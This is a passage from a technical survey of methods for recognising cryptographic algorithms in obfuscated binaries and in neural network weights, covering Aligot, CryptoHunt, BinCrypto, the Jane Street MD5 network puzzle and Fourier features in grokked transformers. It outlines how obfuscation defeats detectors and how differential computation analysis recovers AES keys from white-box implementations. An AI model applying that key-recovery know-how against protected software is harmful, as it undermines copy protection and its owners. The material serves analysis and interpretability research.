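With x = 3 and y = 5, for example, the XOR is 6 and the AND is 1, which gives 6 + 2 × 1 = 8. An obfuscator can replace every addition in the MD5 step with an expression like this, and then replace the additions inside those expressions. The program still computes MD5, but the node with four inputs has disappeared. A new rule could undo this trick, but the obfuscator could then switch to another.

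Hu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Cryptographic Function Identification via Similarity Analysis with Path-Insensitive Emulation*, measured how obfuscation affected the tool's results on OpenSSL's cryptographic library. The tool correctly matched 6.4 per cent of the cryptographic functions when the obfuscator replaced instructions with longer equivalents. It matched 23.9 per cent when the obfuscator instead added fake branches, and 11.9 per cent when the obfuscator broke functions into blocks that a central dispatcher runs in turn.

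### Later comparisons and learned graphs

Even without obfuscation, Hu and colleagues found that Where's Crypto had an average recall of only 40.9 per cent across builds of nine libraries and took 6.7 seconds per function. This result is not directly comparable with the 30 successes out of 30, because they counted every function whose name mentioned one of 40 algorithms, including many supporting routines, and used unoptimised builds as the references. It is harder to excuse the tool's error on an optimised build of Camellia, a Feistel cipher, where it missed the Feistel structure and reported AES.

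Shang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *FoC*, reported an even lower figure. They counted 70 instances of cryptographic primitives in four binaries. Where's Crypto? found four of them, and the constant scanner Signsrch found 21. By their account, Where's Crypto? supports only four named algorithms, so it could not have found most of the 70. Their own language model, trained to describe decompiled functions in words, found 46 and wrongly reported five others.

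Shang and colleagues also developed the strongest later method that still uses graphs. It combines the language model's output for a function with a graph neural network (a network that takes a graph as its input) and some cryptographic features to turn each function into a list of numbers. Similar functions should get similar lists, so the method doesn't require an exact match. They tested it on pairs of functions built from the same source for different processors and with different compilers, and hid each correct partner among 100 wrong ones. The method ranked the correct partner first 91 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the best of the older methods. However, it needs a reference copy of the function, so it can't replace a signature that can recognise an unpublished cipher by its family.

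Other researchers have avoided data-flow graphs. Benedetti, Thierry and Francq (2017), in *Detection of cryptographic algorithms with grap*, matched the order in which instructions can run, using patterns from compiled copies of AES and ChaCha20. Pacteau and colleagues left out data-flow graphs for speed, and their classifier took a median of six seconds per malware sample. They also objected that a data-flow signature depends too much on the implementation it came from, and the trouble with AES in Botan and OpenSSL supports this. Their claim that such methods cannot identify proprietary ciphers is too strong, because the family signatures found ten. *Static Detection of Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms in Stripped Binaries* found no existing data-flow signatures for the post-quantum algorithms that Kestrel finds by their constants.

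## Running the code and comparing outputs: from Aligot to current emulators

An obfuscator can replace every instruction in a program, but it must keep the program's results the same. If ransomware encrypts files with an obfuscated copy of AES, the files still contain ordinary AES ciphertext. An analyst can therefore ignore the instructions, run the code and check whether its outputs match what AES would produce from the same inputs.

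The difficulty is that a running program handles millions of values, and nothing marks one of them as the key and another as the ciphertext. Gröbert presented a tool in 2010 that finds them by trial and error:

1. It runs the program under Pin, an Intel tool that records every instruction along with the values it reads and writes. This record is called an execution trace.
2. It reassembles larger pieces of data. A 32-bit processor usually reads a 128-bit block in four parts, so the tool joins values from neighbouring addresses if the program accessed them at about the same time.
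3. It lists every piece of data that has the right size to be a key, an input or an output.
4. It runs a reference implementation of AES on each pair of a possible key and a possible input, and checks whether the result is among the possible outputs.

A match identifies the cipher and gives the analyst the key. When the download program curl fetched a page over an encrypted connection, the tool recovered the key, plaintext and ciphertext for 94 per cent of the AES blocks. Gröbert also ran it on the ransomware GpCode, using a file that repeated the text "DDDD3333". The tool reported a 256-bit AES key and a 16-byte ciphertext identical to the first 16 bytes of the encrypted data.

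The curl test took 16 minutes, but malware could take much longer. *Detecting Encryption Functions via Process Emulation and IL-Based Program Analysis* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2012) cites a case where Gröbert's team needed 14 hours to trace one sample and eight more to analyse it. Zhao and Gu's tool saves time by first comparing the size and instruction mix of each piece of code with those of known algorithms. It tests the data only where these are similar. Without this filter, the analysis took 10 to 50 times longer. The tool identified the right algorithm in all eight test programs, none of which was obfuscated.

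### How convincing a match is

An AES block has 128 bits, so it can take 2¹²⁸ values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If the key or the input is wrong, the output is effectively random and matches a given value with probability 1/2¹²⁸. Suppose a trace contains 10,000 possible keys, 10,000 possible inputs and 10,000 possible outputs. Trying them all takes 10¹² comparisons, and the expected number of chance matches is

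10¹² / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

One match is therefore enough. TEA has 64-bit blocks, which raises the expected number of chance matches to about 5 × 10⁻⁸, still negligible. But with 32-bit outputs, the same search would produce about 230 chance matches. Learned algorithms often have even shorter outputs, and different algorithms may agree on most inputs, so matching a network's outputs is seldom as conclusive as matching TEA's.

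The calculation covers only coincidental matches and does not help with functions so simple that unrelated programs also compute them. The one-time pad, for example, encrypts a message by XORing it with a key of the same length, so a program that XORs two images would match it perfectly.

The calculation also doesn't measure how often the method misses a cipher. The tool can only identify a cipher that runs during the recording and is in the library of reference implementations. It also has to find where the cipher begins and ends, because a half-finished encryption won't match any reference implementation. Gröbert's tool had trouble finding these boundaries in obfuscated programs, where junk instructions can separate two reads of the same key by a long stretch of the trace.

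### Aligot: using loops as boundaries

*Aligot* (Calvet, Fernandez and Marion, 2012) divides a program into loops instead of functions, to get boundaries that would survive obfuscation. Compilers usually mark the start and end of a function in recognisable ways, but an obfuscator can remove those marks. Loops also suit the search for ciphers, which repeat the same operations many times.

A loop is normally a piece of code that jumps back to its own beginning. Obfuscators can create such jumps artificially, by cutting a function into pieces and having a central dispatcher run a different piece each time round. They can also remove real ones by writing out the repetitions one after another. Aligot therefore ignores jumps and looks for repeated instructions in the trace. A stretch of the trace is a loop if it has the form

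αⁿβ, with n ≥ 2,

where α is a sequence of instructions and β is the beginning of another repetition, possibly empty. To find loops inside loops, Aligot replaces each loop with a label and searches again:

```
A B B B C A B B C     B repeats, so call that loop X
A X C A X C           A X C repeats, so it is an outer loop
```

The inner loop runs three times in the first half of the trace and twice in the second. Without the label, the two halves would look different and Aligot would not detect the outer loop.

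Aligot next works out each loop's inputs and outputs. It groups bytes that are next to each other in memory, provided that the same instruction in the loop reads or writes them. An input is a value that the loop reads before writing to it, and an output is one that the loop writes. Calvet and colleagues illustrate this with a one-time pad whose key and message are side by side in memory:

| | Value in hexadecimal |
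|---|---|
| Key | deadbeefdeadbeef |
| Encrypted message | cafebabecafebabe |
| Output | 1453045114530451 |

Aligot separates the key from the message because different instructions read them. It also collects irrelevant values, such as memory addresses and the loop's counter.

Some ciphers use several loops in a row. RC4, for instance, has one loop to shuffle its table and another to produce random-looking bytes. Aligot links two loops if the first writes data in memory that the second reads, and treats each linked group as a possible cipher. It also tests smaller parts of each group, in case the program passes one cipher's output to another.

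In the last step, Aligot runs the reference implementations. The order of the inputs is unknown, and the program may have split one of them into pieces, so Aligot tries the values in every order and combination. Even the one-time pad gives 22 possible eight-byte inputs. An analyst can shorten the search by removing values that are obviously addresses.

### A misplaced bracket

Calvet and colleagues tested Aligot on eight programs of their own and seven malware samples. Public reports said that one of the samples, Storm Worm, used TEA, but Aligot found no match. The team read the code and found that it had TEA's block size, key size and constant, and very similar arithmetic. The difference was in the brackets. At one point, TEA subtracts the first of these expressions from half of the block, whereas Storm Worm subtracts the second:

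```
TEA          ((y << 4) + k2) ⊕ (y + s) ⊕ ((y >> 5) + k3)
Storm Worm   (y << 4) + (k2 ⊕ y) + (s ⊕ (y >> 5)) + k3
```

Calvet and colleagues found the same faulty code on a Russian website, named it "Russian-TEA" and added it to the library. Aligot then found it in the banking malware Silent Banker, where four of the older tools had reported TEA. They took the shared mistake as a strong sign that the two programs had the same authors or the same code base. Shared authorship seems the less certain of the two, since anyone could have copied the code from the website.

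With Russian-TEA in the library, Aligot gave a correct answer for all 15 programs, including three that the team had protected with a commercial obfuscator, AsProtect. Some answers were partial. AES handles its first and last rounds differently, so Aligot checked only the rounds in between. In RSA it recognised modular multiplication but not the whole algorithm, because the work in RSA's main loop depends on the bits of the key, so the loop doesn't repeat exactly.

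Aligot was also slow. The malware samples took between 51 minutes and 15 hours each, and most of that time went into finding loops.

### CryptoHunt: comparing formulas bit by bit

Aligot works only if the program stores its data in the same form as the reference implementation, or at least in pieces that Aligot can put back together. An obfuscator can prevent this by packing a 15-bit number and a 17-bit number into one 32-bit word. The program unpacks them inside the loop and computes the right answer, but Aligot finds one input where the reference implementation takes two.

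In 2017, Xu and Ming, in *Cryptographic Function Detection in Obfuscated Binaries via Bit-precise Symbolic Loop Mapping*, introduced a tool called CryptoHunt to deal with this. It also records a trace and looks for loops, but then translates one pass through the loop into a logical formula for each bit of output. If a loop adds a and b, for example, the two lowest bits of the sum are

s₀ = a₀ ⊕ b₀
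s₁ = a₁ ⊕ b₁ ⊕ (a₀ AND b₀).

Packing a and b into one word moves their bits to new positions, but the formulas are the same once the bits are renamed. CryptoHunt therefore has to match each bit in the program to its counterpart in the reference. Trying every possible matching is infeasible, since even 32 bits can be matched to 32 others in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

CryptoHunt narrows the possible pairings by setting one input bit to 1 and the rest to 0, then counting how many output bits become 1. Suppose the reference has outputs x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂. Setting x₁ turns on both outputs, while setting x₂ turns on only one. If input bit y₂ turns on two outputs in the program, it must correspond to x₁. CryptoHunt repeats this with other inputs, tests the remaining pairings on random values and sends those that pass to a theorem prover. The narrowing step reduced the number of queries to the prover by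 about 95 per cent.

If the prover succeeds, the two loop bodies give the same output for every possible input, whereas Aligot's comparison covers only the inputs in the trace. But the proof covers only a single pass through the loop, not how many passes the program makes or what happens before and after them. The chosen loop also has to be distinctive. RC4 encrypts with a plain XOR, which would match a lot of ordinary code, so Xu and Ming used the part that generates the key stream.

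CryptoHunt found the algorithm in all 25 open-source projects it was tested on, five for each of TEA, AES, RC4, MD5 and RSA, even when both the instructions and the data were obfuscated. Aligot failed whenever the data were obfuscated. It also missed AES in unobfuscated Libgcrypt, because the reference came from OpenSSL and the two libraries divide the work of the inner loop differently.

The test was narrower than 25 projects would suggest, because the projects reused code from a few libraries. Every tool detected an algorithm either in all five of its projects or in none. The results for rival tools also depend on who runs them. Gröbert's tool found nothing in any of the programs in the Aligot study, but Xu and Ming got it to recognise unobfuscated TEA.

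CryptoHunt reported no cryptography in ten ordinary programs, including compression tools and web servers, even after Xu and Ming inserted well-known cryptographic constants into them. That is encouraging, but ten programs are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Analysing a trace took 16 to 43 minutes.

CryptoHunt also recognised a variant of XTEA from malware that attacked web servers. Xu and Ming report that the variant repeated the cipher's loop only 11 times and used the constant 61c88647 in place of 9e3779b9. The change of constant may not be real, because a compiler could have produced it by turning a subtraction into an addition. The two constants add up to 2³², so in 32-bit arithmetic adding one is the same as subtracting the other. The variant's starting sum, cc623af3, is also consistent with the standard constant, since it equals 11 times that constant in 32-bit arithmetic.

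### Emulating code that never runs

Both Aligot and CryptoHunt miss any cipher that the program doesn't use while they are recording. Ransomware might wait for a command before encrypting anything, and some malware quits if it detects a tool like Pin. BinCrypto, a tool by Hu and colleagues, avoids the problem by emulating each function separately with random numbers as inputs, so it doesn't depend on how or whether the program would reach that function.

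BinCrypto emulates the function on random inputs but follows both sides of every branch, including sides that the inputs would rule out, and merges the results where the paths meet again. If a variable b is 7 on one side and 3 on the other, BinCrypto records it as the range [3, 7], and if the next instruction doubles b, the range becomes [6, 14]. Following both sides covers all the code, not just the one path the inputs would normally take, and merging avoids having to follow every combination of branches separately.

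The drawback is that BinCrypto no longer computes the function's exact output. The range [3, 7] includes 4, 5 and 6, which neither side of the branch produces. BinCrypto therefore records the sequence of values that a function reads, writes and returns, and measures how similar this sequence is to the one from a reference function with the same inputs. To compare two ranges, it divides the number of integers they share by the number in at least one of them. The ranges [0, 3] and [0, 1] share two integers out of four, so they score 0.5. BinCrypto then picks the reference with the highest total score. A high score is evidence of similarity, but it comes with no equivalent of the 3 × 10⁻²⁷ calculation.

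Hu and colleagues measured how often the highest-scoring reference was correct:

| Test | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Same source code, different compilers or settings | 83.2% |
| Different library from the reference | 68.3% |
| Obfuscated code | 55.0% |

These figures cover only cryptographic functions, so they don't measure how often BinCrypto would mislabel an ordinary function. When several answers tied, the result counted as correct if the right answer was among them. In four common programs, including the web server Nginx, BinCrypto found 31 of 34 core cryptographic functions, but it gave a single correct answer for only 17.

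Many errors occurred because a compiler had pasted one function into another, which mixed their values together, and others because one version read data a byte at a time while the other read several bytes at once. BinCrypto did find all ten known uses of cryptography in eight ransomware samples. It took about three seconds per function, but PostgreSQL, a database program with more than 30,000 functions, took over 16 hours.

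### Looking for intermediate values

White-box cryptography tries to hide a key even from someone who can inspect and control the whole program while it runs, such as the owner of a device that plays copy-protected films. The designer builds the key into large lookup tables and encodes the intermediate values. Gröbert's method fails here because it needs to give the key to the reference implementation, and the key never appears in memory as a separate value.

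Bos, Hubain and colleagues (2017), in *White-Box Cryptography*, describe an attack called differential computation analysis, which requires no knowledge of the tables. It looks for signs of a value that the cipher must compute on the way to its output. For AES, a suitable value is

S(p ⊕ k),

where p is a byte of the input, k is the corresponding byte of the key and S is the S-box. The attack works as follows:

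1. Run the program on many random inputs and record its memory accesses each time.
2. Guess the key byte k, and use the guess to predict one bit of S(p ⊕ k) for each input.
3. Divide the traces into those with a predicted bit of 1 and those with a predicted bit of 0.
4. At each point in the trace, subtract the average of the second group from the average of the first.
5. Repeat for all 256 possible values of k, and choose the one that gives the largest difference.

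A wrong guess divides the traces almost at random, so the averages should be close. The right guess should produce a clear difference wherever the memory accesses depend on the predicted bit. The encoding often leaves some of this dependence. An attacker can find the 16 bytes of an AES-128 key one at a time, which takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸.

A clear difference is also evidence that the program follows the steps of AES, because the prediction concerns an intermediate value. Interpretability researchers look for intermediate values in a similar way with a linear probe, a simple model that tries to predict a value from a network's activations. If h is the list of activations, the probe's prediction is

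w · h + c,

where the researcher fits the weights w and the constant c to examples. As in differential computation analysis, the researcher runs the system on many inputs, calculates what the suspected algorithm would have computed for each and looks for that value in the recordings.

A probe is more likely than differential computation analysis to produce a false match by chance. Differential computation analysis tests each point in the trace separately, and the researcher can use the 255 wrong guesses for a key byte to see how large a difference can arise by chance. A probe combines many activations and can fit a small set of examples by accident, so the researcher has to test it on new examples and compare it with probes trained on meaningless labels.

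A probe can predict a value perfectly even if the network never computes it. Suppose one activation holds a and another holds b. A probe with weights of 1 and 1 will predict a + b exactly, because the probe does the addition itself. The S-box makes this unlikely for AES, since no simple sum of the input bits gives S(p ⊕ k). If a network might be adding numbers, the researcher also needs to use patching to check whether changing the supposed sum changes the answer accordingly.

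## A network that computes MD5: the Jane Street puzzle

In February 2025 the trading firm Jane Street published a neural network as a puzzle. Anyone could download its weights, but solvers had to work out what it did. The network computes the MD5 digest of a short text, with one mistake, and checks whether the digest equals a stored value. This appears to be the only documented case of people identifying a standard cryptographic algorithm inside a network's weights.

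On the puzzle page, Jane Street pretended that the weights had been found under a neolithic burial mound, and suggested starting with the last two layers. Almost every input gives an output of 0, including the sample input, "vegetable dog", so the obvious goal was to find an input that gave a different output. In a later blog post, Jane Street described how a university student called Alex found one.

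### An equality test made of ReLUs

Alex first noticed that all the weights were whole numbers. Training changes weights by small fractions and would almost never leave them all whole, so this must have been a compiled network, meaning that somebody wrote the weights to carry out a particular program.

The last layer has 48 inputs and one output. According to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), an independent solution, its weights are sixteen 1s, sixteen −2s and sixteen more 1s, in that order, and its bias (a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum) is −15. The layer before it has 48 neurons in three groups of 16. The groups have identical incoming weights, so they all receive the same 16 numbers, but their biases differ by one from group to group.

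Let v be one of the 16 numbers and x the value stored for it in the biases. Together, the two layers compute

h = ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

The first stored value is 199, which gives these results:

| v | ReLU(v − 200) | ReLU(v − 199) | ReLU(v − 198) | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 199 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 210 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 0 |

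The same holds for any x. If v is smaller than x, all three terms are zero. If v equals x, only the last term is positive, and it is 1. If v is larger than x by a whole number d, the sum is (d − 1) − 2d + (d + 1) = 0. So h is 1 when v equals x and 0 when v is any other whole number. The test works only for whole numbers, since v = 199.5 gives 0.5.

The last neuron adds up the 16 values of h and subtracts 15. The result is 1 if all 16 bytes match and zero or negative otherwise. A final ReLU turns negative results into 0. The network therefore works like a password check, turning the input text into 16 bytes and accepting only one particular sequence.

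This design also defeats the usual way of searching for an input, which is to calculate how a tiny change to the input would affect the output and then move the input in whichever direction raises the output. With a wrong input, the output normally stays at exactly 0 after any tiny change, so the calculation gives no direction. Jane Street did this on purpose, to make people work out what the network was computing.

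### Simplifying two million neurons

The remaining layers had to contain some function that turned text into 16 bytes. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* puts the total at 2,721 linear layers (Jane Street's post gives 2,500). Alex spent hours tracing connections by hand and found no part he could understand.

He then tried to find the right input without understanding the function, by turning the network into an integer linear program. This is a set of linear equations and inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers, and standard software can solve many such programs. A ReLU becomes linear once it is known whether its input is negative, so Alex added an unknown for each neuron to represent this. The solver ran for a long time without finishing.

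Next he tried to shrink the problem. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80 per cent of the neurons just copied a number from the layer before. Alex wrote rules to remove these and other unnecessary neurons:

- If a neuron has a single input with a weight of 1, merge it with that input.
- If all of a neuron's incoming weights are positive, its ReLU never has a negative number to remove, so connect its inputs directly to the next layer.
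- If two neurons in a layer have the same inputs and weights, merge them.

Applying such rules repeatedly reduced the network from roughly two million nodes to 75,000. The rules resemble those that Lestringant and colleagues used to rewrite data-flow graphs. Every input and weight was a whole number, so rounding was not a problem, and the simplified network still gave exactly the same outputs.

The network does so much copying because it has no equivalent of a transformer's residual stream, which carries information past the layers that don't need it. Every layer has to copy whatever a later layer will use. MD5 works on a block of 512 bits and uses each part of it several times. Copying 512 bits through 2,721 layers would take about 1.4 million neurons, most of the network's two million.

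The solver still couldn't finish. Alex then went through the network one layer at a time, worked out the largest value each neuron could reach, and found that many could only be 0 or 1. This let him switch to a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. He used a separate variable for each possible value of each neuron, about 200,000 in all. After a day the solver had reduced these to 20,000 but could get no further.

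Finding the input from the stored bytes means reversing MD5. In the MD5 specification, *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm*, Rivest (1992) conjectured that this would take about 2¹²⁸ operations. Alex could simplify the network, but this didn't make the function it computes any easier to reverse, and he would have had the same trouble with a short, clear MD5 program.

### Guessing that it was a hash

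Alex next thought about the puzzle's designer. The puzzle had to be solvable, and a solver would probably have cracked a network of random weights. A designer who wanted to rule out brute-force search might well choose a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and hash functions are the standard example.

He compared this idea with a plot of the layers' widths, which repeated in 32 periods of length 48. He then asked ChatGPT whether any common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation, and the answer, according to Jane Street, was that roughly all of them do. That answer was lucky, since MD5 has 64 steps, not 32, which Rivest arranged in four rounds of 16.

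Another solver counted 64 repeated sections, each 84 layers long and each reading four characters of the input, the amount MD5 uses per step. That count fits the size of the network closely. If a ReLU layer follows each of the 2,721 linear layers, there are 5,442 layers, and 64 × 84 accounts for 5,376 of them. The other 66 would be enough to prepare the text and compare the digest. Alex's 32 periods are compatible with this if each contained two steps, but 32 periods of 48 layers would cover only 1,536 layers. The 48 could be a mistake for 84, since 32 periods of 84 linear layers would cover the same part of the network as the other solver's 64 sections.

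Either way, the repetition only suggested a hash function and didn't show which one. To find out, Alex gave the network some text, computed several common hashes of the same text with ordinary programs, and looked at the network's second-to-last layer. Before the ReLU, one group of neurons in that layer holds v − x for each byte, so adding the stored value x gives v. The 16 bytes recovered this way matched the MD5 hash and none of the others.

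This is the same test that Gröbert's tool ran on binaries, but it was much easier here because Alex knew exactly what the input was and where to find the output. All 128 bits were as unlikely to match by accident as those of an AES block. But other functions could agree with MD5 on the texts he tried, and Alex knew he had not proved that the network always produced an MD5 digest.

### How ReLUs can compute MD5

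MD5 consists of bitwise operations, rotations and additions. If neurons hold only 0 or 1, a few ReLUs are enough for the bitwise operations:

| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| NOT a | 1 − a |
| a AND b | ReLU(a + b − 1) |
| a XOR b | a + b − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1) |

The mixture f in MD5's first round works like a switch: wherever b has a 1 it takes the bit from c, and elsewhere it takes the bit from d. Two neurons per bit can do that, with the formula

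ReLU(b + c − 1) + ReLU(d − b).

To rotate a number seven places to the left, the next layer reads each bit from seven places further to the right, which requires no arithmetic.

Addition is harder because of carries. Adding 1 to ffffffff changes all 32 bits, and a network that passed the carry along one bit at a time would need dozens of layers for each addition. A parallel carry adder first finds, for every position at once, whether it creates a carry and whether it would pass one on. It then combines these results for groups of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 positions. Jane Street's version needed about 20 layers and drops the carry out of the top bit, as 32-bit addition requires.

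The network's computation is exact. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) proves that ReLU networks can do modular addition exactly, with depth and width that grow in proportion to the number of digits. The proof applies to networks constructed for the purpose and is not evidence that training would find the same weights.

### The bug at 32 characters

While testing longer inputs, Alex found that the network stopped giving the right MD5 digest at around 32 characters. He spent two days tracking down the fault, hoping it would offer a way to reverse the function.

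He had Google's model Gemini write an ordinary implementation of MD5, then recorded the value of each of the program's variables at each step. He searched every repeated block of the network for neurons with the same values, and matched all the neurons to parts of the algorithm. Some groups of neurons held exactly the bits of a variable, and others held partial results used to compute the next one. A random neuron has an even chance of matching a single bit on any one input, so 32 neurons in a row would all match by accident only about once in four billion tries.

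With this map, Alex could run the network and the program side by side on a long input and look for the point where they parted. The fault was in the first seven layers. MD5 adds the length of the message, in bits, to the end of the message, and it splits this number into bytes with the lowest byte first. A byte can't hold more than 255, so a length of 256 should carry over into the next byte. The network never carried:

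| Characters | Length in bits | Correct bytes | Network's bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 248 | 248, 0, 0, 0 | 248, 0, 0, 0 |
| 32 | 256 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 256, 0, 0, 0 |
| 48 | 384 | 128, 1, 0, 0 | 384, 0, 0, 0 |

When the network then converted the impossible byte 384 to binary, it produced the "bits" 130, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, lowest first. One gets the same result by subtracting 128, 64, 32 and so on down to 2 from 384, and putting the remaining 130 in the lowest place. Logic built for 0 and 1 can give odd results when an input is 130. For example, the XOR formula above turns 130 and 0 into −128.

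MD5 reads the part of the message that contains this length in only four of its 64 steps (15, 26, 36 and 51). The first 14 steps are therefore correct even for a long input. Step 15 goes wrong, and the error spreads to the rest because each step uses the results of earlier ones. A version of MD5 with the affected steps changed can reproduce the network's mistakes.

The bug shows that matching outputs on tested inputs can be weak evidence about untested ones. The network accepts up to 55 characters, the most that fit into one MD5 block along with the padding and the length. Its output is correct for texts of 0 to 31 characters and wrong for longer ones. Nearly anything a person would type as a quick test is shorter than 32 characters. Yet if each character can be any of the 95 printable ones on an English keyboard, fewer than one in 10⁴⁷ of the possible texts are that short. A tester who picked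 at random from all possible texts would have concluded at once that the network does not compute MD5, and missed that it contains nearly all of the algorithm.

A formal proof could have missed the bug too. CryptoHunt, the tool that compares loops bit by bit, could in principle prove that one of the repeated blocks matches a step of MD5 when its inputs are valid bits. But the bug is in the layers that prepare the message, before the first block.

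### The answer, and a shortcut to it

Alex couldn't find a way to exploit the bug. He wrote to Jane Street about it and learned that it was unintentional. The intended solution was to work out that the function was MD5, read the target digest from the biases, and guess the text. Small hints, including "vegetable dog", suggested that the text was two lowercase English words separated by a space.

He had already tried all pairs from a list of the 10,000 most popular words, about 100 million guesses, without finding the answer. With a longer list he found it was "bitter lesson", after a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, which argues that general methods using lots of computation tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge.

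*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* reached the answer in about 1.2 seconds with a program that read the digest from the biases and tried phrases from Sutton's essay. The first phrase worked, and the program skipped the other 2,719 layers. This is a fair demonstration of how exposed the stored digest was, but anyone who already knows to use MD5 and Sutton's essay has most of the solution.

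The same write-up reports running the whole network on five texts. The output was 1 for "bitter lesson" and −15 for the others, including "vegetable dog". (Jane Street's 0 is this −15 after the final ReLU.) These runs confirm the answer, but they are weaker evidence about the algorithm than Alex's test. A network that produced the right 16 bytes for "bitter lesson" and 16 zeros for everything else would have given the same outputs. Alex compared whole digests, so he would have detected such a network with almost any text.

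Some details in the write-up are wrong. It dates the puzzle to 2026, and it states that every wrong input gives −15 or less, although a digest with a few correct bytes would score higher. It also prints two versions of the target digest, which differ by one digit. The bytes it lists in decimal match the version ending in e37595fa7c.

### Constants, structure and behaviour in the network

Searching for MD5's sine constants, which is probably how an analyst would have started with a binary, would fail on the network's file. The network handles each bit separately, so a constant such as d76aa478 would most naturally appear as a pattern of 32 zeros and ones spread over many weights or biases. The file also stores those as floating-point numbers, in which a plain 1 is usually 3f800000. It works better to look for the constants after finding the network's repeated sections. The solver who counted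 64 of these sections noticed that each used its own constant and that the size of the bit shift varied between them. In MD5's first round the shifts are 7, 12, 17 and 22, repeating, and the later rounds have their own sets. Finding all 64 constants and shifts in the right order would leave little doubt about the algorithm, even without running the network.

Nobody seems to have identified it that way, though. That solver had seen the additions, XORs, constants and shifts, but still spent days treating the function as a deliberately weak cipher made up for the puzzle. The solver then described the structure to ChatGPT, which suggested MD5, and confirmed it by hashing some known text. Alex started from much vaguer structural evidence and confirmed the guess with the same check. Matching the neurons to variables came afterwards and gave the best evidence that the network follows MD5's steps.

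Nearly all of this was possible because the network's designers compiled it by hand. The whole-number weights made it obvious that there was a program to find, and let Alex simplify the network without changing its answers. Because the designers kept bits in separate neurons, with no superposition, he could find each MD5 variable in one place. They also repeated the same circuit for each of the 64 steps, and there is no general reason to expect training to do that. Even Alex's guess that the network computed a hash relied on its having a designer, since he made it by asking what a person would choose for a hard but solvable puzzle.

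## Networks that learn addition: a spectral fingerprint and its rivals

Small networks trained on modular addition often learn to represent numbers as sines and cosines. This leaves a signature in the weights that is probably the closest thing in a trained network to the constants that identify AES or MD5 in a binary.

### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking", and here it suggested that the network had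 found a general method.

The method treats each number as an angle, as a clock face does with the hours, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. Write p for the modulus, k for a whole number called the frequency, and w for 2πk/p. For each of a few frequencies, the network does the following:

1. It looks up cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb in its embedding matrix, which stores a vector for every number.
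2. Its attention and MLP layers combine these using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
   sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb
3. Its output weights give each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c).

The network adds the scores from all its frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total. A cosine is at most 1, and here it equals 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which means c is the right answer.

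Suppose p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. Two frequencies give these scores:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answer. Adding a second frequency raises this margin to 1.60, because different wrong answers score well at each frequency. Extra frequencies matter more for larger moduli, since with p = 113 the margin would be only 0.0015 at any single frequency.

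### Reading the spectrum

The embedding matrix holds 128 values for each of the 113 numbers from 0 to 112. The first value for each number, taken in order, forms a sequence that a Fourier transform can split into waves. Doing the same for the other 127 values and adding up the power at each frequency gives the spectrum of the matrix. In the trained network, six of the 56 possible frequencies had nearly all the power, whereas in a matrix of random numbers the power at each frequency would typically be within about 9 per cent of the average.

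Five of the six frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) appeared again in the weights that turn the MLP neurons' activations into scores. One sine and one cosine at each of these five frequencies reproduced those weights with an error under 0.55 per cent. Random weights would almost never produce such a spectrum.

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network used the waves. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores seriously harmed its performance, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss, a measure of error, by 70 per cent. When they deleted the ten wave directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) runs a similar test on small multilingual models. These models could still do modular addition with only five Fourier components,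 and failed without them.

Unlike MD5's constants, the frequencies vary between training runs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies a head start. A scanner therefore has to look for a spectrum with a few strong frequencies, rather than for 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 specifically. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) measures this sparsity with Fourier frequency density. The measure works well for modular addition, but modular multiplication needs a different one, based on the balance between sines and cosines. The sparse spectrum also appears in other architectures, including the recurrent networks in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025).

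### Clock and Pizza

The identities in step 2 multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies the values it copies by shares that depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when attention can't do this multiplication. They trained one standard transformer to add modulo 59, and another whose attention shares were fixed, so that its attention layer could only add the two embeddings. Both learned the task perfectly and put the numbers on circles.

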